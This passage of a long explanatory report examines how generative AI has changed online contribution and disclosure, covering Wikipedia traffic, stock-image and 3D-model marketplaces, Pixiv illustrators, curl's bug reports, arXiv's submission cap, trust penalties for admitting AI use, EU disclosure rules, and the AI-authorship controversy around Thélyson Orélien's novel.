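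Visits to Wikipedia have fallen by less. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Google began showing AI summaries to American users in May 2024 but did not show them by default in the European Union until 2025. Search visits to the average English article fell by 15.7% between the five months before the American launch and the eight months after it, while visits to the average German article fell by 10.8%. If English articles would otherwise have followed the German pattern, the summaries reduced their visits by 5.45%. A comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

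About two-thirds of the decline on English Wikipedia therefore also happened on German Wikipedia, without the summaries. Part of this shared decline may be seasonal, and part may come from people in every country asking ChatGPT instead. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's visitors are in the United States, so if the summaries affected nobody else, American visits must have fallen by 12% to 14%.

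Chatbots send people to other sites even less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another site, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, even though one session can contain many questions.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes its warning that "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" as a result. The fear is reasonable, since people have to visit an article before they can correct it, but the evidence that this has happened is weaker. One study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that readers turned away from articles resembling ChatGPT's output, but found less sign of a fall in editing.

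### How slop could drive readers away

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. A careful piece of writing is worth 10 to a reader and a careless one is worth 2. Reading either costs 5 in time and attention, and the reader cannot tell them apart beforehand. If *p* is the share of careful pieces, the average piece is worth

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*.

This covers the cost of 5 only if *p* is at least 37.5%.

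Suppose a site has 40 careful pieces and 60 careless ones. The average piece is worth 5.2, so people keep reading. Then ten more careless pieces arrive, which cuts the careful share to 36.4% and the average value to 4.9, and the readers leave. The 40 careful pieces are as good as before, but their makers have lost their audience. Some of those makers stop contributing, which lowers the careful share further and gives readers less reason to return. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade. Buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one, so the owners of good cars don't sell.

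The outcome changes if readers can easily tell careful pieces from careless ones. Suppose checking a piece takes 1 unit of effort, and they read only the careful ones. If each careful piece leaves them 5 units better off before counting the effort of checking, looking is worthwhile as long as more than 20% of pieces are careful. A good label, editor or filter could therefore keep readers on a site that a flood of careless work would otherwise drive them from. But generative AI can also make the checks readers already use less reliable, as it did with cover letters on Freelancer.com.

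Many people say they are tired of slop, including the Reddit user who was thinking of going back to cable television, but complaints don't show how many people leave. Marketplaces are a better test because they record what buyers do.

### Stock images and 3D models

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large site that sells stock images, the generic pictures that journalists and businesses use. The site began admitting AI images in December 2022 but, for legal reasons, kept them out of markets where pictures include brand names. Goldberg and Lam used those markets as a comparison.

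Where the site admitted AI images, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%. Sellers who didn't use AI left at a rate of about 23%, or 230 a month, and sales of non-AI images fell substantially. But total sales rose by 39%. Sellers who didn't use AI lost out, as in the illustration, but here because buyers wanted the AI images.

The site was unusually well protected against a market for lemons, because staff reviewed every image for quality and sellers had to label AI work. The newcomers' pictures were also decent. In a later summary, Goldberg (2026) reported that quality had risen by 10% overall and by 2% among non-AI images, probably because the weaker human artists had left. The artists who stayed moved into niches, but this may not protect them for long, because in the 2025 paper small niche markets were the ones where AI took over production almost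 completely.

CGTrader sells 3D models for games, films and 3D printing. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads between June 2025 and May 2026 but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. Tangermann (2026) concluded in *The Economy Has Spoken* that AI slop is almost worthless.

Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of purchases probably overstates buyers' dislike of AI models. All the uploads were new, but the purchases presumably included older models from a catalogue of more than two million that people have been filling since 2011. New human-made models would also look unpopular when compared with fifteen years of earlier work. AI's share of purchases more than tripled over the year, from about 1% to 3.5%. By CGTrader's figures, buyers of AI models paid about 42% of what others paid for the rest, so they did not consider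 AI models worthless.

Buyers also seem to have objected more to the quality of AI-generated models than to their origin. In CGTrader's survey, 20% had tried them and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing and 5% thought they worked well. A model for 3D printing has to be watertight and correctly scaled or it won't print. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told 404 Media in *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* that what matters most is whether a model meets the required standard. CGTrader had a commercial interest in buyers sharing that view, as it had recently announced a partnership with the technology company Tencent on AI modelling tools.

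CGTrader's buyers bought 5.1% more models than the year before, despite the flood of listings. But the average price fell by 9.7%, which implies that total revenue fell by about 5%, and that revenue was spread across more listings. In July, CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) carried complaints from sellers on CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

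Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post pictures in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI, a writing service, launched an image generator that was very good at this style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, but only 4% of new comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character looking the same from panel to panel.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the generator's effect on people who did not use AI. Compared with comic artists, illustrators posted 10.1% less after the launch. Illustrators who linked to sites where they sold their work posted 14.3% less. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which readers use to save pictures they like. Posts and bookmarks fell more for subjects that AI users had taken up heavily. An illustrator who mostly drew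 popular characters such as Pokémon might therefore lose more of her audience than one whose subject AI users had ignored.

This is better evidence that illustrators were losing recognition than that searching had become tiring. Kim and colleagues did not ask the illustrators why they posted less, but artists who merely disliked AI on principle would have had no reason to cut back more on some subjects than on others. The most exposed illustrators also adapted by drawing a wider range of characters and avoiding the tags that were most common on AI pictures.

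*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports less withdrawal from the same site. The number of new human creators fell from 69,326 in early 2022 to 66,463 in early 2023, or about 4%, and recovered after Pixiv tightened its rules on AI in May 2023. Creators with accounts at least five years old stayed as active as before. The two studies can both be right, because an artist who goes from posting ten pictures a month to nine is still active.

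### Bad bug reports, then good ones

curl is a free program for transferring data, and nearly every phone, car and television contains a copy. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. For some years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, recounts on the blog where he also published *The pressure* (2026). His team had needed to read about seven reports to find one real flaw, and now needed to read more than 20.

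Stenberg blamed AI slop for much of this and tried several remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise.

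From about March 2026 the slop disappeared and most reports were accurate, but the work got harder. Reports arrived at four or five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Stenberg already worked 50 hours a week, and his wife began to worry about him. Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* quotes the announcement that the project would accept no reports that month, a break it called the "curl summer of bliss". On 26 October the team began handling minor flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help.

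Early the next month, the curl team received 45 reports in one email from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team classified 5 as real vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, 3 as not bugs, and 1 as completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 described something to fix, but volunteers still had to read all of the very long reports.

Some people tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replies that these reports aren't slop because they are usually correct, and that ignoring a real flaw would betray curl's users. Unlike the readers in the illustration, who can leave when the average piece is no longer worth the effort, a conscientious maintainer has to read an accurate report and finds it harder to turn away than a bad one. Better AI therefore saved curl from slop but didn't reduce anyone's workload.

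Other projects could not cope with the bad contributions. In March 2026 Jazzband, a group of volunteer programmers that let every member change its shared code, announced that it was winding down. It had relied on trusting strangers, which was no longer safe. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, wrote that only one in ten AI-generated contributions met project standards (quoted in Willison 2026).

### arXiv limits submissions

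arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers, usually before other scientists have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, in every subject. A rejected paper counts towards the limit, because a moderator has spent time on it too.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained the decision for arXiv. People could once write only so many papers, and moderators dealt with the few who sent far too many. AI removed that limit. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two more years to reach 40,363 in September 2026. At the earlier pace, they would have reached about 24,700. That month's papers produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every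 five papers.

闻乐 (2026) describes arXiv's complaints about thin papers and "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several submissions. A scientist who once wrote one solid paper a year because writing was slow can now get five thin ones from the same work.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions limits science to what volunteers have time to handle. She argues that researchers with AI tools can now move from one question to the next in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The cap does restrict careful, productive scientists along with people who submit junk, but without it everyone would wait while moderators sorted through the submissions, which would also slow good science. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap until it has better tools.

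Boboris reports that the number of papers each author submits a month to sites like arXiv has risen sharply, so the cap on each person's submissions should remove some of the excess. But it can't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting.

### decomp.dev closes

The hobbyists who used the website decomp.dev had a different problem, because AI did their work well. They rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs. In the strictest form, a volunteer studied a game's machine instructions and wrote code that a computer would translate back into exactly the same instructions, in the same order. A group could spend years on one game, and decomp.dev tracked its progress. Willison describes how a coding agent greatly sped up the work on the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*.

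404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that the site announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) noted that rebuilding games suits AI agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. Poor-quality AI work and the burden of checking it therefore can't explain the closure.

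Suppose ten friends expect to spend two years rebuilding a game, and then a stranger with an AI agent finishes it in a weekend. Anyone who only wanted the source code is better off, but the friends may also have wanted the puzzle, the company and the credit for solving something difficult. They could carry on by hand, as people still do crosswords, but it is hard to feel useful doing work that somebody has already finished. Sousa feared something similar for families who made their own music.

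Other makers describe the same attachment to the work itself. Alexander Spivak, who sells models on CGTrader, told 404 Media that he had nothing against AI but had not found a way to use it and still enjoy himself. "The most important thing is the process of creation," he said. People who work mainly for pay can welcome a tool that does the job faster, but volunteers often have no pay to make up for it if the tool takes away the part they liked.

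### Older trends and the "dead internet"

People had other reasons to post less in public. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that private messages, small groups and disappearing posts were the fastest-growing kinds of online communication. Someone who used to post holiday photographs on Facebook may now send them to a family chat, where researchers cannot count them. In *Have we passed peak social media?* (2025), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported that time spent on social media peaked in 2022, according to surveys in more than 50 countries. Slop was not yet common in people's feeds, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have hastened it.

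A fall in posting after 2022 is weak evidence that AI caused it unless there is a comparison group that AI affected less. The studies of Wikipedia, Pixiv and stock images each have such a group, so they are more convincing than Stack Overflow's raw counts.

The "dead internet" theory began as a conspiracy theory that bots had secretly replaced most people online. A milder version worth taking seriously holds that machines now make most web content. The marketing company Graphite ran a sample of English-language articles through an AI detector and found that about half of those published in late 2024 were mainly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, but even roughly half is a large share for a technology that had been popular for two years.

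However, Graphite also found that about 86% of the articles in Google's results were written by people. The share of AI-made work varies widely between sites, from 4% of new comics on Pixiv in late 2022 to 40% of long posts on LinkedIn, according to a disputed estimate by Pangram. The web has many machine-made pages that few people visit, which is a problem for search engines but doesn't mean the internet is dying.

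Automated programs viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Many of these programs were collecting text for AI systems, and most of what they viewed was written by human volunteers. The inattentive readers Sinker describes at least saw the advertisements around the articles, but a bot cannot donate, or notice a mistake and decide to become an editor.

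### People who contribute more

Generative AI has also drawn contributors to shared sites. On the stock-image site, it added about 940 active sellers a month, many of whom may never have been able to draw or take a good photograph. Most of arXiv's extra papers have human authors, some of whom will have used AI to write good English for the first time.

Existing artists can also gain from image generators. NovelAI's generator was leaked shortly after its launch. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) compared orders for anime pictures with orders for wallpaper on an art marketplace before and after the leak. Anime artists lowered their prices but received more orders and earned more in total. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders, so newcomers with the generator had not displaced them. Much of the new demand came from individuals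 who wanted something simple and cheap.

This study and the Pixiv study measured different things, though their results for the same generator look like opposites. Artists on Pixiv post pictures for free and hope for attention, which AI pictures can take from them. Buyers on the other site had already decided to pay somebody. An artist could lose bookmarks on Pixiv while filling more orders on the other site. She would then have good reason to post less and sell more, and anyone who saw only her Pixiv page would think she was giving up.

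Google's AI Overviews may even have helped Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study that found more comments, from more people, in Reddit forums after exposure to the summaries. They suggest that Reddit gained because the summaries often link to it, though it seldom ranked near the top of the ordinary results. Wikipedia lost visits even though the summaries often cite it too. It already ranked highly, so it had less to gain from a link, and an encyclopedia article is easier to summarise than an argument that the reader wants to join.

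## The cost of admitting AI use, 2025–2026

Labeling a story as AI-made can lower both its rating and people's opinion of whoever added the label. A teacher who admits to using Claude may lose students' confidence, and a designer may lose a client, so both have a reason not to mention it.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that admitting to using AI lowered trust every time. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less, so a designer they would otherwise have rated 5 out of 7 for trust would get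 a 4.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann add that the drop was only slightly smaller among participants who viewed technology favourably. Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through a detector.

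These experiments compare people who admit to using AI with people who say nothing about it. Participants presumably assumed that the second group had worked without AI, but that assumption is becoming less safe. The gap between the groups may therefore narrow because people start to distrust those who say nothing, even if they think no better of those who admit to using AI.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that what somebody does is proper in its setting. People still expect a person to do the grading or the designing, so admitting AI use looks like breaking the job's unwritten rules. For a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they asked 130 people to imagine a human resources manager telling them that she screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and explained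 them in writing. They thought the practice unusual, doubted the manager's commitment to her job, or found her approach insincere. An experiment then found that disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, commitment and sincerity, as well as trust.

The interviews are weaker evidence than they appear, because the wording of the questions suggested some of the answers. Schilke and Reimann told participants that one kind of appropriateness depends on whether people see an activity as "common practice", and participants replied that this one wasn't. The researchers defined another kind as doing what is right and sincere, and then counted complaints about insincerity. The other 54 participants, more than four in ten, had no such concerns about the manager.

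### Lazy or less competent

Colleagues may also think that someone who uses AI is lazy. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, and Dolan (2025) describes each in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

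The second experiment showed that they were right to worry. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups, so they were evidently reacting to the use of AI rather than to the need for help. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

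In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. They knew that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate did. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer daily users. Abel and Johnson's readers offered about as much for a story when it was labelled as AI-made as when it was not, but these managers acted on their opinion of AI even with money at stake.

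The last experiment was designed to find conditions that would reduce the penalty. Its 1,006 participants judged candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital tasks, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI tended to think AI users were lazy and therefore less suitable, especially for the manual tasks. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, where participants thought AI users were slightly more suitable than other candidates.

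This result is more encouraging than Schilke and Reimann's finding that even frequent users of AI trusted people less for admitting they used it. The two results are compatible, because a manager may expect that an applicant who uses AI will handle more emails, but doubt that the applicant will have read them.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) suggests that a good result earns an AI user little credit because AI reduces the effort and ability a task needs, so observers can no longer infer either from the result. Observers in the study assumed that the AI user was less hardworking or less able. They were judging strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee with a long reputation for hard work.

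Reviewers who could inspect the work still penalised its author for apparent AI use. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author 9% less competent. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, which conflicts with Reif's results. One possible explanation is that engineers judging their own trade bring prejudices about who is good at it, whereas Reif's participants read short descriptions of people in many occupations.

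The penalty seems to be largest when the work is supposed to express someone's feelings. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people thought less of someone who used AI for social tasks, partly because it suggested that the person did not care. They were far less critical of using it to write code or organise a schedule. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) tested 261 readers on six kinds of writing. Readers thought an author less trustworthy, competent, likable and caring after learning that the author had used AI, especially for emotional and personal writing. Those who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some even approved.

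### Whether to admit it

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a worker 10 points of reputation, and that having somebody else expose it costs 40. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding it costs 40*p* on average, which is less than 10 whenever *p* is below 25%. In general, if admission costs *a* and exposure costs *e*, concealment pays when

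*p* < *a*/*e*.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments support the assumption that the penalty for being exposed (*e*) is larger than the penalty for admitting AI use (*a*), but they don't show how much larger. If *e* were only 15, concealment would be the better choice as long as the chance of getting caught was below 67%.

Suppose that ten colleagues all use AI and that the chance of exposure is 5%. Nine hide it and lose an average of 2 points each. The tenth dislikes lying, so admits using AI and loses the full 10. Their manager also thinks the other nine did everything themselves, so the honest one looks like the weakest of the ten. A company that promotes people on reputation will therefore tend to promote those who hid their AI use.

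Hiding AI use becomes riskier with repetition. If each project carries a 3% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once over ten projects is about 26%, just above the threshold at which admitting it is the better choice, provided that one admission covers all the later projects. By this calculation, people who will work together for years do better to admit AI use early, while someone making a single job application does better to keep quiet.

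### Students, workers and authors who keep quiet

*College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, found that most students use AI but many don't disclose it. The students feared that it would harm their own thinking, but used it anyway because they thought their classmates did. According to Das, students ask why they should meet a standard that others ignore, and this makes secrecy feel acceptable.

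In May 2026 Princeton's faculty voted to supervise all in-person exams, ending a 133-year-old honour code. This raises *p* in the illustration but does not reduce the penalty for admitting AI use.

Most office workers, by contrast, say they are open about using AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of knowledge workers had used AI in the previous month and that nearly 80% were entirely open about it with managers and colleagues. Atlassian sells software to offices, and people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey. But colleagues see one another's work every day, so more candour is to be expected in an office than in an exam hall. The same research found that people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend AI users for prominent projects, even when the work was identical. Most workers apparently disclose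 their AI use despite this penalty, or work where it is smaller.

Scientists disclose AI use much less when they don't have to. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) cites an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asked authors to disclose language model use for its 2026 meeting, and 64% of submissions included a statement. It made the statement compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the 2027 statements and found none that reported using no AI.

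The best-known advocate of not disclosing AI use is Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist who writes under pseudonyms. Hart gave authors this advice in an interview with the Guardian, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) links to the original feature, which the Guardian published on 14 November.

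Hart has published more than 370 novels with AI in 20 months, about one every day and a half, under 21 pen names. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) gives Hart's own figures of over a million books sold and more than $1 million earned, or about a dollar per copy. Hart writes the concept, characters and outline, uses AI to produce drafts, and employs a proofreader to look for errors and "AI tells", which lowers the chance of exposure. The pen names presumably limit the damage from exposure, because a reader who catches one still has 20 others to find.

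Hart has also been harassed for being open about using AI. After a New York Times article described the method in February 2026, strangers published Hart's private details and threatened the family, according to PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*. The podcast's hosts, who favour AI, argued that such bullying only leads people to hide their AI use. Their argument is self-interested but plausible, since threats make it riskier to admit using AI.

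In The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, the publisher Elizabeth Ann West says of AI-written romance, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." If readers didn't care, nobody would need to hide it. West's own company publishes only AI-generated novels and says so on their Amazon pages. Her remark weakens one possible defense of Hart, that a romance novel doesn't claim to be the unaided work of the person named on its cover. Hart told the Guardian that some authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters.

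Amazon requires authors who use its Kindle publishing service to report AI-generated content to the company, but these reports do not inform readers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than Amazon, though it does not affect most novels. Its transparency provision, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and distinguishes providers, who supply an AI system, from deployers, who use one in their work.

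Providers must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. People must also be told that they are talking to a chatbot unless this is obvious, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes as depicting real people, places or events.

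Article 50 exempts providers from marking the output of ordinary editing help that doesn't substantially change the user's input. Deployers must still disclose a deepfake in an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. They must also disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

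A romance novel does not inform the public on matters of public interest, so the Act does not require Hart to tell readers about the use of AI. The company whose chatbot drafted the novel must give the text a machine-readable mark, but readers won't see it, and a thorough rewrite may remove it. The same goes for the ginger cat and most other AI slop, because it deceives nobody about a real person or event.

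The exception for reviewed text is sensible in that it rewards care. A newspaper has to label an AI-written report on the city budget only if it publishes the report without checking it. But most Americans told Pew they want to know whether a person wrote an article, and they will not learn that from this rule.

### AI reviewers and honest papers

Conferences that require disclosure assume that honesty won't harm a sound paper. Leysen and colleagues tested this in October and November 2026 by having six AI models review versions of 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The versions of each paper differed only in their statement on AI use, so the statement explains any consistent difference in ratings. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Each range covers all the models given that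 statement and the different ways of prompting them for a review.

| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helped with methods and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and ran experiments and drafted the paper, with authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 |

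None of the differences for the three kinds of assistance was statistically significant, and the margins of error rule out an average penalty of more than about a fifth of a point. So using AI to fix grammar did little, if anything, to lower a scientist's ratings from these reviewers, whereas people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments were trusted less even when they had used AI only for proofreading. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings when AI had run the experiments, and all six did when AI had done all the work.

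The largest fall in rating came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took off 4.12 points when it gave only a rating and 0.51 when it had to write a review first. All five language models also lowered their ratings less for the statement about running experiments when they wrote a review first. Leysen and colleagues do not test this difference, but it suggests that a label matters less to a reviewer that has had to examine the work.

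They then simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers and only one author admits that AI ran the experiments. For the models with a significant effect, an accepted paper would lose its place 8 to 18 percentage points more often when reviewed with the admission than when reviewed again without it. Real conferences use several reviewers, so the effect there could be smaller.

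Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers with doubts should examine the evidence, code and data instead of lowering the score, and that conferences could require the statement on AI use but hide it from reviewers. This seems right when reviewers can check the work, but often they can't rerun the experiments. Who ran them is then relevant, especially if nobody promises to answer for mistakes. The statement that AI did everything was also the only one admitting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, so the reviewers may have penalised that omission.

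The experiment did not test human reviewers. Leysen and colleagues cite one study in which machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher when they knew how people or AI had produced them, and most often chose the version that AI had edited. The penalty evidently depends on the profession. Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude helped design their experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

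### If everyone had to say

A rule that made everyone disclose AI use would stop honest users from losing more than those who hide it, but it would not necessarily reduce the penalty. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI, and that 20 admit it and 40 hide it. If colleagues do not suspect anyone who keeps quiet, only the 20 who admit it are penalized, losing 10 points each, or 200 in total. If all work is accurately labeled, all 60 lose 10 points each, or 600 in total.

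The colleagues may instead have worked out that half of the 80 silent employees use AI, and taken 5 points off each of the 80. The total is then already 600, with 200 of it falling on the 40 people who never used AI. Labels would leave the total unchanged but move all of it to the users. Labels therefore spread the penalty in the first case and redistribute it in the second, but don't remove it in either.

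The penalty itself shrinks only if people change their minds about what AI use means. Universal labels might help, because AI use would stop seeming unusual once people saw the label on every report. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people respond to colleagues' AI-assisted work, argues that as AI becomes standard, observers learn less from knowing who uses it. Atlassian found that the tendency to think AI users lazy almost disappeared in companies that celebrate AI use, although such companies may also attract people who never thought this.

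When people compete for a fixed number of places, an equal penalty for everyone doesn't change who gets in. If every ICLR paper lost 0.3 points, the conference would accept the same papers. But the reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' study lowered some papers' scores more than others, so the ranking could change.

Familiarity with chatbots is unlikely to make people more accepting of an AI-written love letter or apology, because knowing that everybody uses them gives the reader no more reason to think the sender meant it.

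A label with only the words "AI used" also becomes useless once nearly everyone has to use it, because it covers both a corrected comma and a novel generated in 45 minutes. More detailed labels would be more informative, but they give authors a new reason to understate AI's role. Many of the ICLR authors wrote that AI "assisted" them, a word that fits almost any share of the work. Publishers like West, who already disclose their AI use and have to compete with authors who don't, may gain the most from an enforced rule.

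## Accusations of AI use and proof of human authorship, 2025–2026

People who admit to using AI can lose trust and work, so many hide it, and some readers and clients have started trying to catch them. People who did not use AI may then have to convince others of that, which is hard because a finished text or picture often shows no sign of how it was made.

### The Goncourt Prize drops a novel

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was one of the most successful French-language novels of autumn 2026. Inspired by Orélien's own life, it follows a protagonist who leaves gang-ridden Haiti and travels through several countries to Canada. The Paris publisher Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights, according to an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. The novel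 won a prize from the bookselling chain Fnac (Chauvin, 2026, *Rentrée littéraire 2026*). On 2 September the Académie Goncourt put it on the 16-title longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize. The winner gets about €10 but can sell hundreds of thousands of extra copies, according to Murua (2026) in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*.

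An anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Report Your Claude") then alleged that AI had written almost the whole novel. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), an analysis with Pangram's detection software supported the accusation. The software's designer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain.

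Orélien denied using AI. He called the campaign a racially motivated attempt to silence him and promised a file proving he had written the book. franceinfo's *L’écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA* reports that Philippe Claudel, the academy's president, at first urged caution and said he always gave the benefit of the doubt.

Journalists then found plagiarism in his earlier work. The Montreal newspaper La Presse reported that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article in The Philippine Star. Radio-Canada found that his 2010 novella contained phrases from a French book published in 1960. Orélien later acknowledged the plagiarism. This is a reason to trust his word less, but it does not show that AI wrote a novel in 2026.

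The academy removed the novel from its longlist on 25 September. It said that "several credible researchers and journalists" had concluded that AI had, "in all likelihood", very largely produced the book. AFP noted that detection tools had given different results. A month later, in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), Claudel said that everything had pointed the same way, whichever detector one used. His statement conflicts with AFP's unless they refer to different tools.

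Readers kept buying the book for a while. On 30 September it was France's best-selling novel, according to *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt* (Chauvin, 2026). Its Canadian publisher, Boréal, said in mid-October that sales had slowed since the controversy began, but gave no figures. Some French buyers were probably curious and others did not believe the accusation, so the sales do not show that readers accept novels written by AI.

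### What the publishers found

Both publishers supported Orélien in September. Grasset expressed its "absolute trust" in him, and Boréal stood by his work but suspended his promotional tour. On 17 October, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that Orélien had given up assembling his file. Boréal respected that decision, though it would have preferred definitive answers. It was planning to reprint the novel.

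Four days later Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien and cancelled the reprint. In an explanation quoted in Ndongo's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, the company said it did not want to investigate its own authors, but in this case it had gathered every working version of the novel and commissioned an outside analysis. The analyst found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. Boréal concluded that Orélien had used AI while writing the book, although he had repeatedly assured it that he had not. The German publisher Rowohlt also dropped the novel, according to Entangled Text.

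If the analysis is correct, it contradicts Orélien's claim that he never used AI, but it does not establish the academy's larger claim that AI wrote most of the book. A tag might get into a file whether a chatbot wrote a whole chapter or only corrected its spelling. Boréal said it still did not know how much Orélien had used AI, and Legouge (2026) made the same point in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*. In RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), Orélien still maintained that he had written the book himself.

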